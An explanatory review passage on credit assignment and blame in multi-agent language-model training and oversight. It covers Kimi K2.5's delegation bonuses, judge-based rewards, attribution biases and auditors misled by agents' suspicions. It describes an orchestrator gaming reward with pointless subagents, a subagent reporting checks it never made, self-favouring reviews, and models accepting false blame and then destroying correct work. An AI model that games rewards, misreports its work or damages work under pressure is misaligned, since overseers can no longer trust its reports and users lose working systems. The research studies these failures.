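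With four continuations per message, C3's rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with rankings based on sixteen fresh continuations. Rankings from two separate sets of sixteen had a correlation of only 0.73, so C3 had little room to do better. Chen, Sun and colleagues trained a two-agent team in which one agent plans and the other solves a mathematics problem. The team scored 82.8 percent on the MATH500 benchmark when trained with C3, 74.5 percent with MAGRPO, which gives every decision in a run the same score, and 69.3 percent with MAPPO, which uses a critic. On an easier benchmark, C3 and MAGRPO tied at 93.4 percent.

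The large gap on MATH500 appeared under a tight limit of 512 tokens per response. With a limit of 2,048 tokens and a partly different set of benchmarks, C3 improved the starting model by 2.3 points on average and MAPPO by 1.2.

With this small team, C3 used 37 percent fewer training tokens than MAPPO in the longer setting. For each problem, it generated two plans and four solutions to each, for a total of ten messages, where eight independent runs would have needed sixteen. C3 needs much more compute when every decision gets four alternatives with four continuations each, as in the researchers' tests of reliability. A ten-agent chain then needs 160 partial reruns, and a swarm with 4,000 steps would need 64,000 if every step were treated the same way.

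In longer chains, C3 also has smaller differences to measure. To test its reliability, the researchers split each message's continuations into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the messages in the same order. For the opening message, the correlation between the halves was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. The noise roughly doubled between two agents and ten, but the bigger change was that the true differences between alternative messages almost disappeared. The first agent in the long chain only read the problem, so its wording barely affected the result. More reruns would help to detect a small effect, but the extra computation could soon outweigh the benefit.

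C3's estimates are unbiased only if the trace records everything that affects what happens next, or if the system can resample any random part. A live website or a changing database can violate that condition. Zhang proves that when something important is missing from the record, it can be impossible to determine even whether credit should be positive or negative. Suppose a subagent uses database A whenever a hidden server is up and database B whenever it is down, and every run succeeds. A might always work while B works only when the server is down, or B might always work while A works only when the server is up. The logs are identical in both cases, but choosing A deserves credit in the first and blame in the second.

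### Methods from late 2026

As of May 2026, Zhang had found only one method, C3, that estimates counterfactual credit for individual messages. Several newer methods avoid most reruns by asking a language model to judge each contribution.

LEAD-RL, from Wu and colleagues, is the best documented. A judge model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, sees the question, the correct answer, the subagent's instruction, its report and the evidence its tools returned. It doesn't see the team's final answer. It labels the report helpful, neutral or harmful, and the label controls how much of the team's advantage $A$ the subagent receives:

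$$A_{\text{sub}} \propto \begin{cases} \max(A, 0) & \text{if helpful} \\ A & \text{if neutral} \\ \min(A, 0) & \text{if harmful} \end{cases}$$

The team's result can't lower a helpful subagent's reward or raise a harmful one's. If the judge is less than 80 percent confident, the report counts as neutral. The orchestrator always gets the team's advantage unchanged.

LEAD-RL reached 73.5 percent accuracy, compared with 71.0 percent for the shared reward. It also shortened the work from 323 steps to 244, counting only the slowest subagent when several ran at once. Wu and colleagues suggest that more reliable reports led to fewer follow-up searches, though they didn't measure this. Accuracy was only one point higher than before reinforcement learning, which could be due to chance. The share of helpful reports rose to 31.5 percent, but the judge's rubric also guided the training, so the subagents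 may partly have learned to satisfy that judge.

Whether the accountant's checker shares in the reward depends on how the judge labels its report. In a run where every rate is right, the judge might call the claim about forty pages fabricated evidence and label the report harmful, and the checker would then gain nothing from the team's success. But the rubric also says that an unsupported statement of the right answer is neutral, which would let the checker keep its share. By contrast, the reader copied a wrong rate of 15 percent, and a judge that knows the correct rate may label that harmful, even though the reader had no way to know that the scan was wrong.

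Some methods compute Shapley credit for smaller units than agents. *CASI* (2026) assigns it to individual searches by comparing results with different sets of searches, then adds a correction to the shared advantage. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) divides a team's findings into separate claims. It compares three reward rules using an example in which two members report the same correct finding and a third makes only wrong claims. Rewarding members for their own success rewards the shared finding twice. A team reward gives the third member as much as the others. Shapley credit splits the reward for the shared finding between the two who reported it and penalizes members for their own wrong claims.

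Other researchers use credit to rewrite agents' written instructions, leaving the model unchanged. In *MASkills* (2026), a language model explains how the result would have differed without each skill (a reusable piece of guidance) that an agent used. It also comments on anything that no single skill explains, which may point to a missing skill. *Which Agent's Skill Should Change?* (2026) compares several team runs on the same question to decide which agent's guidance to revise. An engineer can read and challenge explanations like these, which isn't possible with a change to billions of model weights. But even a plausible explanation of what would have happened without a skill is weaker evidence than rerunning the task without it.

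### When a shared reward may be enough

*Avalon-M1* (2026) takes the opposite approach and trains every agent on one collective advantage, with no individual credit. The agents learn their roles and hierarchy during training instead of having the developer assign them. The paper points out that in the video game StarCraft, agents trained on the team reward alone matched methods with counterfactual baselines or value decomposition. In a game of hide-and-seek, agents with a shared policy and a team reward learned to divide the work by themselves.

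Those results are a serious objection to elaborate credit methods, though they may not carry over to language models. Simulated games take so little compute that they can be repeated millions of times, which lets the noise in the reward average out. A single run by a team of research agents can use hundreds of thousands of tokens, and Wu and colleagues trained on only four runs per question.

Comparisons at equal compute would help settle the matter. Computing SHARP's credit nearly doubled the time per batch, so a team with a shared reward could have trained on almost twice as many batches in the same time. C3's test was fairer because all three methods used eight runs per problem, and C3 performed best. But its team had only two agents and worked on problems whose answers a program could check.

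## Crediting the decision to delegate

A credit method can judge a subagent's work by changing or hiding its report and comparing the resulting answers. The orchestrator's decision to start the subagent is harder to judge because the trace contains nothing about how the run would have gone without the subagent. If the accountant's orchestrator had compared the rates with the page images itself, there would have been no checker, no instruction to it and no false report.

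### Why logs can be misleading

Suppose an orchestrator always delegates hard tasks and never delegates easy ones. It succeeds at 50 percent of the hard tasks by delegating them, and would have succeeded at only 20 percent by itself, so delegation raises its success rate on those tasks by 30 percentage points. Someone who compared only the success rates in its logs would see delegation as lowering success by 40 points, because the orchestrator succeeds at 90 percent of the easy tasks it does alone.

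| | Hard tasks | Easy tasks |
|---|---|---|
| With subagents | 50% | never tried |
| Alone | never tried (would be 20%) | 90% |

The 40-point figure compares hard tasks with easy ones, so it would be the effect of delegation only if the orchestrator did as well alone on hard tasks as it does on easy ones. More runs would make the 50 and the 90 more precise, but they wouldn't show how often the orchestrator would succeed alone on hard tasks. If it could do 70 percent of them alone, delegation would be harmful, yet the logs would look the same. The logs alone show only that the effect on hard tasks is between a loss of 50 points and a gain of 50.

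In the survey of reinforcement learning for multi-agent systems, Zhang describes this as a problem of non-identifiability, meaning that the data fit more than one answer. The quantity an overseer wants is

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid G_{\le t}, \text{delegate}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid G_{\le t}, \text{don't delegate}]$$

where $R$ is the reward and $G_{\le t}$ is everything that happened up to the decision. Zhang observes that ordinary traces can't determine this difference unless they cover both choices from the same point or the analyst adds assumptions. Zhang offers this as an informal observation, but the example is enough to show that the problem is real.

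The decision also changes which agents exist. Counterfactual baselines hold the other agents' actions fixed, but if the orchestrator works alone, there are no subagent actions to hold fixed. Shapley values divide a reward among a given set of agents, and here that set depends on the decision. Hiding the checker's report doesn't solve this, because an orchestrator that had planned to work alone would have opened the pages itself. Among the 84 works in the survey, Zhang found no method that gives credit for deciding not to delegate.

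### Trying both choices

The most direct solution is to return to the moment before the decision and continue several times with delegation and several times without. In the example, it would take nearly 40 runs of each to distinguish a 50 percent success rate from a 20 percent one with reasonable confidence. Smaller differences need many more. If the system can't return to an earlier point, a developer can instead make it work alone on a random tenth of the hard tasks. It would then succeed on about three fewer of every hundred hard tasks, because ten of them would have a 20 percent chance of success instead of 50.

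GRPO provides some of this information without extra runs, because it samples several attempts at each task. If the orchestrator delegates in four of eight attempts and works alone in the other four, training compares the two choices on the same task. This works best for a decision at the start, because later in the run the attempts have diverged and the orchestrator no longer faces the same decision in each.

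There is also nothing to compare if the orchestrator always makes the same choice. The eight advantages add up to zero, so an opening decision that all eight attempts share gets no net push. An orchestrator that never delegates can therefore stay that way, however much delegation would help.

Assumptions can sometimes replace the missing runs. Suppose the orchestrator delegates whenever a task involves more than twenty files. Tasks with twenty files are probably about as hard as tasks with twenty-one, so comparing their success rates gives a fair estimate of the effect of delegation near that limit. Applying the estimate to tasks with two hundred files would be much riskier.

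Another option is to train a critic to predict the reward of each choice. According to Zhang, the Puppeteer system uses a critic to train an orchestrator that chooses which agent works next, while the subagents stay unchanged. A critic avoids the need to replay every decision, but it still needs suitable training data. If the orchestrator did only easy tasks alone in that data, the critic may predict 90 percent for hard tasks too, repeating the mistake in the logs.

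Puppeteer's reward has few extra terms. Zhang notes that methods with simple rewards like this one typically report larger gains over their own baselines than methods with elaborate rewards, but cautions that the methods use different tests, so their gains can't be compared directly.

### Kimi's temporary bonuses

Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) gives the name "serial collapse" to the habit of never delegating. Kimi's orchestrator can use tools itself, so it has a real choice between delegating and working alone. To make it try both, Moonshot adds two bonuses to the reward for the task:

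$$r = r_{\text{perf}} + \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}}$$

- $r_{\text{perf}}$ pays for the success and quality of the final answer.
- $r_{\text{parallel}}$ pays for starting subagents.
- $r_{\text{finish}}$ pays for subtasks that the subagents complete.

Zhang describes $r_{\text{parallel}}$ as a reward for genuine speed-up, but Moonshot calls it an "instantiation reward". An orchestrator could therefore collect it by starting many subagents with nothing useful to do, which Moonshot calls "spurious parallelism". The completion bonus is meant to prevent this, although an orchestrator could still assign trivial subtasks that always finish.

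Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose $r_{\text{parallel}}$ is the number of subagents divided by twenty, $r_{\text{finish}}$ is the share of subtasks completed, and both bonuses have the same weight. The table shows the average total reward.

| Strategy | Success rate | Weights 0.2 | Weights 0.1 | Weights 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subagents | 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Three useful subagents, all finish | 80% | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
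| Twenty pointless subagents, all finish | 70% | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Twenty pointless subagents, none finish | 70% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

With weights of 0.2, the strategy with the highest reward is to start twenty subagents on trivial work, even though it has one of the lowest success rates. The completion bonus doesn't prevent this because it only rules out subagents that don't finish. With weights of 0.1, useful delegation is slightly ahead. With weights of zero, the reward depends only on success, and pointless delegation does worse than working alone.

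This is why Moonshot gradually reduces both weights to zero during training. The bonuses get the orchestrator to delegate often enough to learn from the results, and they are no longer needed once it has learned. Kimi's launch announcement describes this as encouraging parallelism early and then shifting focus to task success. Moonshot hasn't published the schedule, and Zhang warns that an orchestrator can slide back into working alone as the bonuses shrink.

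Moonshot also limits the orchestrator's time, which it measures in critical steps. At each stage, it counts the orchestrator's own steps and those of the slowest subagent:

$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t} \left( S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)} \right)$$

Suppose each of the accountant's forty contracts takes two steps to read. One agent working alone needs 80 steps. If the orchestrator uses one step to start four readers with ten contracts each, the total is 21. If it gives 31 contracts to one reader and three to each of the others, the total is 63. The measure therefore rewards an even division of work, but it doesn't penalise an extra subagent that does nothing useful, as long as it finishes before the slowest reader.

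The training tasks also encourage delegation. Many are too broad for one agent to finish within its step limit, although the prompts never include instructions to work in parallel. The orchestrator can learn from such tasks when delegation helps, but it probably learns less about when to avoid it.

Moonshot reports that K2.5 scored 78.4 percent with subagents and 60.6 percent alone on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research. But a single agent reached 74.9 percent when it discarded its history to free up space, so much of the benefit may come from giving each piece of work a fresh context. With subagents, the score also rose from 72.7 to 79.0 on WideSearch, which involves filling in large tables from the web, and from 41.6 to 58.3 on Moonshot's own benchmark, whose tasks suit parallel work.

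These figures compare a swarm with a single agent. They support using subagents on such tasks, but they don't show how much the two bonuses contributed.

### Why Moonshot froze the subagents

Moonshot trained only the orchestrator. The subagents were fixed copies of the model from an earlier stage of training, and the training process treated their reports as observations, like search results. *Kimi K2.5* cites ambiguous credit and unstable training as the reasons for this approach. Credit is ambiguous because the correctness of the final answer doesn't show how well each subagent worked.

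Freezing the subagents prevents training from rewarding or penalising them for other agents' work, but it doesn't give the orchestrator accurate credit. If Moonshot's method trained the accountant's system, the orchestrator would still receive the full penalty for a run that a better checker could have saved.

But freezing does make the orchestrator's decision easier to learn. If the subagents were also changing, delegation might add 30 points one week and 10 the next, and the orchestrator would have to keep relearning when to delegate. Moonshot doesn't avoid this completely, because it starts with small subagents to save computation and later replaces them with larger ones. Some tasks that weren't worth delegating to the small model may be worth delegating to the large one.

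The drawback is that the subagents can't improve. A frozen checker would keep reporting checks it hadn't made, and the orchestrator could only learn to work around it, perhaps by giving it fewer pages at a time. Moonshot described this method for K2.5 and may train its newer models differently.

### Training the lead agent and subagents together

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WideSeek-R1*, instead train a single four-billion-parameter model as both the lead agent and its subagents, and give every agent in a run the same advantage. They argue that more complex credit assignment could create new ways to earn reward without doing the task better. But they acknowledge that a shared reward doesn't show whether a failure came from a bad plan by the lead agent or a mistake by a subagent.

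The lead agent's only tool starts subagents, up to ten at a time. It can't run searches itself, so it mainly learns how many subagents to start and what to ask them. To discourage it from starting too many, Xu and colleagues divide each agent's contribution to training by the number of agents in the run. Without this step, a run with ten agents would count five times as much as a run with two.

Dividing each run's weight equally among its agents makes large and small runs count equally, but it doesn't penalize unnecessary subagents. A success with nine subagents gets the same advantage as a success with one. The division also weakens the training signal for the lead agent in large runs, because its decisions carry half the run's weight when it starts one subagent but only a tenth when it starts nine. If the run fails, a lead agent that started nine useless subagents therefore gets a correction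 only a fifth as strong as if it had started just one.

Xu and colleagues tested the model with and without subagents, and trained a separate version to work alone. The WideSearch figures measure how accurately and completely the system filled in the cells of a table, and the other figures are average scores on seven sets of ordinary factual questions.

| Model | WideSearch, alone | WideSearch, with subagents | Factual questions, alone | Factual questions, with subagents |
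|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.1 | 31.2 | 48.3 | 51.3 |
| After training | 28.1 | 40.0 | 57.0 | 59.0 |

Both arrangements ran on the same tasks, so comparing them in the table avoids the mistake in the logs. Subagents added 11 to 12 points on wide searches but only 2 or 3 on ordinary questions. These are averages, so they can't show whether delegating was right for a particular question.

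Training both roles also seems worthwhile. Using the trained model only as the lead agent or only for the subagents improved the WideSearch score by similar amounts, and using it for both worked best. The system is still far from reliable, since only 0.4 percent of its attempts produced a completely correct table. Kimi K2.5 scored 79.0 on the same benchmark, but it has about a trillion parameters, so its score doesn't show that freezing is better.

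### Learning from what happened later

In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a subagent that gets stuck can pause and ask the orchestrator for a different task, more information, other tools or more steps. It has to describe its progress and include evidence for its request. The orchestrator can then correct its earlier decision by changing the assignment, and the subagent continues from where it stopped.

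These requests also serve as training material. The training method has three steps:

1. A language model reads what the orchestrator knew when it made a decision, the decision itself, and what happened next. It judges whether the decision needed correcting and, if so, writes a hint.
2. A fixed copy of the orchestrator sees the original situation with the hint added, which changes how likely it is to choose each possible action.
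3. Training moves the orchestrator's own probabilities, without the hint, towards those of the copy.

The method combines this with a simpler signal that copies decisions from successful runs. The full training loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{outcome}} + \lambda \sum_{t\ \text{flagged}} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi^{+}(\cdot \mid s_t, \text{hint}_t)\big)$$

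where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the orchestrator's probabilities $\pi$ in situation $s_t$ are from the copy's probabilities $\pi^{+}$.

The instructions for step 1 are meant to prevent unfair hindsight. The model may fault only choices that the orchestrator could reasonably have made differently with the information it had at the time. If the user changes the task halfway through, the original instruction doesn't count as wrong. A failure, a timeout or a request for help doesn't by itself show that a decision was bad, and the model must not flag a decision if it is unsure. This standard is close to Chockler and Halpern's idea of blame, which also depends on what an agent knew before it acted.

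In one case, an orchestrator had to find which of 30 postal codes had the lowest property crime rate. It already had the rates for 18 codes, including the lowest, 3.44. It asked a subagent to look up the other 12 and compare all 30, but didn't pass on the 18 rates it had. The subagent found that the lowest rate among its 12 was 12.17 and asked for the missing figures before going further. The orchestrator supplied them, and the run succeeded.

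The resulting hint was to include the earlier rates in the instruction. An outcome reward would have reinforced the bad instruction because the answer was right. The outcome half of this training method also reinforces it, because it copies decisions from successful runs, but the hint counteracts that effect.

In a less clear case, an orchestrator knew that a web page was missing and asked a subagent to look for an archived copy, but gave it only tools for searching and reading pages. The searches failed, and the subagent asked for direct access to a web archive. According to the hint, the orchestrator should have allowed the subagent to run code that could query the archive. That would have been a sensible precaution, but the reason given was that ordinary search had "proved insufficient", which nobody knew when the orchestrator delegated the task. The rule against hindsight therefore depends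 on how well the model applies it.

Feng, Li and colleagues tested the method on an orchestrator with nine billion parameters. They used 165 research questions from the GAIA benchmark and 128 digital-assistant tasks from GAIA2, some of which change while the assistant works. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Training | GAIA | GAIA2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 29.7 |
| Imitating a stronger orchestrator | 72.4 | 43.8 |
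| Imitation, then outcomes only | 76.1 | 46.1 |
| Imitation, then hints only | 75.8 | 46.1 |
| Imitation, then both | 77.9 | 49.2 |

Adding hints to outcomes raised scores by 1.8 points on GAIA and 3.1 on GAIA2, or about three and four more tasks. These gains are encouraging but could be due to chance. The result also depends on the hints' weight. Of the three weights tested on GAIA2, the best gave 49.2 percent and the worst 44.5, below the score without hints. Feng, Li and colleagues prove that some positive weight reduces the expected error in the training signal, but the proof assumes limited bias in the hints and doesn't identify which weight to choose.

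They measured whether the hints improved the orchestrator, but not how often the hints were right about which decision was at fault. The model that wrote the hints was small, and even much larger models often misidentify the step that caused a run to fail. The small model's task was easier in one respect, because it judged one given decision at a time instead of searching a whole log for the decisive one.

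Letting subagents ask for help was useful even without this training. With Gemini 3 Flash as the orchestrator and DeepSeek V4 Flash as the subagents, the system completed 55.5 percent of the GAIA2 tasks. DeepSeek V4 Flash working alone completed 44.5 percent, and the best competing system with subagents completed 43.8 percent.

The hints mostly improve how the orchestrator delegates, by correcting faulty instructions and poor choices of tools. They are much less informative about whether it should delegate at all. The orchestrator in this system can't use the tasks' tools itself, so it has to delegate nearly everything. Even if it could use them, a subagent's request might show that an instruction left out 18 crime rates, but not that the orchestrator would have done better alone. If the orchestrator wrongly decided to work alone, there would be no subagent to make a request, so finding the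 mistake would still take a second run from the same point with a subagent.

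## Whether agents judge their own errors fairly

An overseer can also ask the agents who was at fault. This takes less work than replaying the run, and each agent has seen things the others haven't. But in the accountant's case, the checker might blame the poor scans while the orchestrator blames the checker, and the overseer would have to decide how much to trust each answer.

### Two biases from human psychology

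*Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?*, a 2004 review by Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues, describes people as giving more internal, stable and global causes for positive events than for negative ones. This difference is called self-serving attribution. For example, someone may credit their intelligence for passing an exam but blame the questions for failing one. According to Coalson's summary of the review, the average effect across 266 studies was large, at 0.96 standard deviations.

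Actor-observer asymmetry is the tendency of people to attribute their own actions to the situation, while observers attribute those actions to lasting traits of the person. The psychologists Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett proposed it in 1972, and textbooks came to treat it as established. But Malle, Knobe and Nelson report in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* that a review of 173 studies found an average effect close to zero. The asymmetry held for negative events and reversed for positive ones, so it predicts that an agent will excuse its own failures.

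### One failure seen from two roles

In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the asymmetry in language models. They had GPT-5.1 write 200 records of ambiguous failures, such as a timeout that could have come from a slow server or badly chosen settings. Half involved a person and an agent, and the other half a planning agent and an executing agent.

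Each model read every record twice, once in the role of the agent reflecting on its own failure and once in the role of an outside auditor. Both times it had to choose between an internal fault and an external cause. The table shows how often the answer changed with the role. The first number in each cell is the percentage of records where the model excused the agent in the agent role but blamed it in the auditor role, and the second is the percentage where it did the reverse.

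| Model | Person and agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5 / 1 | 23 / 3 |
| GPT-5 | 22 / 1 | 23 / 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 17 / 1 | 23 / 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13 / 2 | 31 / 8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 / 4 | 29 / 3 |
| QwQ-32B | 18 / 3 | 25 / 4 |

If the changes were random, the two numbers in a cell would be about equal. In the records with two agents, GPT-5.1 accepted the blame 45 percent of the time when it was the actor, and blamed the same agent 65 percent of the time when it was the observer.

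Li and colleagues deliberately left the records without a right answer, so the results can't show whether the actor was too lenient or the observer too harsh. Some of the shift may be role-play, because the models hadn't done the work they were judging and had only read a prompt that gave them a role. When the other party was a person, GPT-5.1 blamed the agent from both roles in 94 percent of the records.

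To reduce the asymmetry, Li and colleagues trained a small model, ReTAS, to give the explanation its role suggests, test that explanation from the opposing side, and then settle on one cause. The causes of errors in the training tasks were known. If an earlier stage hadn't retrieved the necessary evidence, the cause was external, and if the model had the evidence and still answered wrongly, the fault was its own. Training rewarded identifying the correct cause as well as giving the correct answer.

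On financial questions, the share of cases where the model excused itself as actor but blamed itself as observer fell from 22.7 to 5.4 percent, and its accuracy in identifying the cause rose from 50.0 to 71.2 percent. Prompting the untrained model to follow the three steps produced about half of that drop and a third of the accuracy gain. However, the comparison prompts told the model to be a defensive executor or a critical observer, so ReTAS partly removed a bias that the prompts had introduced.

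### Reviewing work the model has just done

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the correctness or risk of actions in their own work, some of which had a known right answer. Each action appeared either in a user's message in a fresh conversation or in the model's own earlier turn. Models often rated the same action more favourably when it appeared in their own turn. Telling a model that it had written something made little difference. The effect was strongest when the model had actually just produced the action.

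In one test, GPT-5 rated its own fixes for software bugs. It rated a working fix above a broken one 99 percent of the time when it did the rating in a fresh conversation, 92 percent when it rated each fix in the conversation where it had written it, and 89 percent when it wrote and rated each fix in a single reply. The ratings were most inflated for broken fixes, and more reasoning didn't consistently help.

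Here the tests show that the fresh reading is more accurate. An overseer who wants a model's opinion of the checker's work should therefore give the transcript to a new instance. Developers who test a monitor only on other models' work may also overestimate how well it will review its own.

### When position looks like self-defence

An agent can also seem to excuse itself for a more mundane reason. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) simulated a six-link supply chain, from certifying raw materials to receiving goods at a shop. One agent handled each link and filed a report. In half the runs, software planted one defect in the documents at one of the first five links. Any agent that noticed a problem could name the link where it thought the problem began. One, three or six companies owned the links, depending on the version.

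The raw figures suggest that agents protected their own companies. The table shows how often they named the right link.

| Agents | Companies | Fault in own company | Fault in another company |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 3 | 13.4% | 44.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 6 | 6.1% | 37.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 42.5% | 59.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 18.5% | 63.8% |

But the two columns also differ in how far the agents were from the fault. This is easiest to see with six companies:

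1. Each company owns one link, so a fault in an agent's own company is always at that agent's own link.
2. An agent at the faulty link finds the defect in the documents it receives and naturally assumes that it came from further up the chain. This is wrong, whoever owns the earlier links.
3. An agent further down the chain makes the same assumption, but now the fault really is further up, so the agent has a chance of being right.

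If every agent blamed the link before its own, no agent would correctly identify a fault in its own company, and the agent just after a faulty link would always be right. The figures would show a large bias even though no agent had considered who owned each link.

To separate the two explanations, Arslan compared agents at the same distance from the fault in the version where one company owned the whole chain. These agents had no other company to blame, but accuracy one link after the fault still ranged from 5.4 to 97.7 percent, depending on where the defect entered. With three companies, accuracy at matching positions was almost the same (97.6 percent instead of 97.7, 1.6 instead of 5.4, and 17.3 instead of 16.4), so ownership explains almost none of the variation once position is fixed.

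This is good evidence against company loyalty in Arslan's chain. It is weaker evidence on whether agents excuse their own mistakes, because the agents were judging defects planted by software rather than errors they had made. Arslan's result is therefore compatible with Khullar and colleagues' finding that the model was most lenient towards work it had actually produced.

### Auditors that repeat what agents tell them

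Arslan's main finding concerns a separate auditor, a Qwen model that read the agents' reports and tried to identify the link where the defect began. When the chain used GPT-4.1 Mini, no agent had named the true origin in 59.5 percent of the defective runs analysed this way. In those runs, the auditor found it only 4.1 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing among the five possible links. The same auditor reached 60.3 percent when it read the original documents instead.

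Arslan then deleted one clause from each report, the one that named the suspected origin, and left the agents' observations in place. Accuracy in those runs rose from 4.1 to 45.2 percent. When an agent had named the true origin, the same deletion lowered accuracy from 70.5 to 55.7 percent. The overall effect therefore depends on how often the agents are wrong. If they miss the true origin in a share $p$ of runs, and the deletion gains $g$ points in those runs and loses $l$ points in the rest, the net change in accuracy is

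$$p\,g - (1 - p)\,l$$

Deleting the clause gains 41.2 points when the agents miss the true origin and loses 14.7 when they identify it, so it helps overall if they miss the origin more than about 26 percent of the time. For the chain of Claude agents, the break-even point was about 25 percent and the agents missed the origin in 27 percent of runs, so the deletion made almost no difference overall.

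The auditor relied just as much on the agents when there was no defect. It accused nobody in the 7,996 defect-free runs it examined where every agent stayed silent. When an agent raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent party in 34.4 percent of runs with GPT agents and 62.6 percent with Claude agents.

Stronger auditors had the same weakness. When the agents' suggestions were wrong, deleting the clause improved GPT-5's accuracy by 8.5 to 23.1 points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 30.5 to 39.0. In a second simulation, of a software delivery process, the gain was even larger, and accuracy did not clearly fall when the agents were right. Both simulations are synthetic, but they support the precaution of showing an auditor what the agents observed before showing it whom they suspect.

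### Private votes and open discussion

Agents' opinions can still be useful if the overseer collects them separately. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) has the agents in a failed run vote on the cause. Each agent first reviews its own part in the run and notes anything suspicious about the others. In the full procedure, they then read one another's reviews and question each other before voting privately.

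They compared this with a single judge that reads the whole log. The tests used three models and three kinds of system: 121 of the automatically assembled teams from Who&When, a simulated clinic that plans robot-assisted walking therapy for children, and a team of twelve agents that makes investment decisions. The table gives the percentage of cases with exactly the right attribution.

| System | Model | Single judge | Own review, then vote | Vote after reading all reviews | Vote after questioning |
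|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 30.6 | 55.4 | 57.9 | 57.9 |
| Who&When | GPT-OSS 120B | 40.5 | 47.9 | 49.6 | 53.7 |
| Who&When | GPT-OSS 20B | 36.4 | 49.6 | 46.3 | 50.4 |
| Clinic | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.3 | 63.3 | 58.0 | 42.0 |
| Clinic | GPT-OSS 120B | 32.0 | 46.7 | 44.7 | 29.3 |
| Clinic | GPT-OSS 20B | 12.7 | 30.7 | 32.0 | 18.7 |
| Trading | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.9 | 85.3 | 36.3 | 66.7 |
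| Trading | GPT-OSS 120B | 33.3 | 83.3 | 34.3 | 48.0 |
| Trading | GPT-OSS 20B | 40.2 | 66.7 | 53.9 | 50.0 |

The full procedure beat the single judge in eight of the nine comparisons, but the agents beat the single judge in all nine when they did not discuss their answers. Reading one another's reviews lowered accuracy by 12.9 points on average, and the questioning that followed recovered only 0.4 points.

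The trading team shows how this happened. In its sessions, a data feed reported financial results from after the simulated date. This was harmless, but most agents mentioned it in their reviews. When they voted independently, they usually named the agent at fault. After reading that several colleagues suspected the Fundamentals Analyst, whose data came from that feed, many kept their own suspect and added the analyst to their vote. Each vote was still partly right, but the analyst now had at least as many votes as the agent at fault. With DeepSeek, the share of unanimous votes rose from zero to 55 percent while accuracy fell by 49 points, so an overseer could easily mistake agreement for evidence that the agents were right.

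Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also gave slightly more weight to votes in which an agent accused itself. This changed none of the results, but the weights were too similar to show whether such votes deserve extra trust. The agents also tended not to blame people. In the clinic, a parent sometimes pushed for too many therapy sessions. Under the full procedure, the GPT-OSS 20B agents assigned blame correctly in none of the 50 runs in which the parent was at fault, and the GPT-OSS 120B agents did so in only five.

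In the trading tests, private voting used 14 to 23 times as many tokens as the single judge, and the full discussion used about 80 to 110 times as many. The judge had only one attempt, so these results don't show whether several independent judges could do as well as the agents with the same number of tokens. On Who&When, private voting also scores below the roughly 65 percent that some newer models reach with a plain prompt.

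### Credit and blame in pairs

In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) studied credit as well as blame, using a game that people had already played. Two players each choose how far to go into dangerous territory, where rewards are higher but a predator is more likely to catch them. They forage at the midpoint of their choices and share the result. Each player then states its own share of the credit or blame on a scale from 0 to 1.

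The 800 agents, all running Llama-3.3-70B, were fairer than the 764 people by one measure of self-serving attribution. On average, the agents claimed 0.031 more of the credit for successes than of the blame for failures, while the people claimed 0.081 more.

The agents were less discerning about failures, however. After a capture, people accepted an extra 0.066 of the blame for each step by which their choice was riskier than their partner's. The agents accepted only an extra 0.036 per step, although they claimed an extra 0.049 of the credit per step when a risky choice paid off. An agent can therefore divide blame almost evenly on average even if its division doesn't reliably show who took the risk.

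The agents' statements were also a poor guide to their behaviour. People who gave more weight to their partner's interests when choosing also showed less self-serving bias, but among the agents this link disappeared after controlling for the distance between the partners' choices. Okada and colleagues warn against relying on agents' self-reports for oversight, although they tested only one older model.

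### Confessing to errors that never happened

Agents also accept blame they don't deserve. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 365 tasks in which the work was already correct, then falsely blamed that work for a later problem. The agent could find the reasons for the original work in its files, but it had no access to the fact that would disprove the accusation. It should therefore have left the work alone and asked for evidence.

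In one task, a manager blames a website's approved security certificate for a fault. No replacement is available, and deleting it would take the site's secure connection offline. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged both facts and deleted the certificate anyway.

The table shows how often five of the fourteen models at least partly accepted the accusation, and how often they damaged the work.

| Model | Accepted the blame | Damaged correct work |
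|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.0% | 23.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 68.7% | 60.0% |

MiniMax-M2.7 had the highest damage rate, at 60.06 percent. Some stronger models did damage without confessing. Opus 5 cited the evidence for the existing work and then damaged it in 11.5 percent of its runs, which was more than half of the runs in which it did damage. An agent's statements about its responsibility can therefore be a poor predictor of what it does next.

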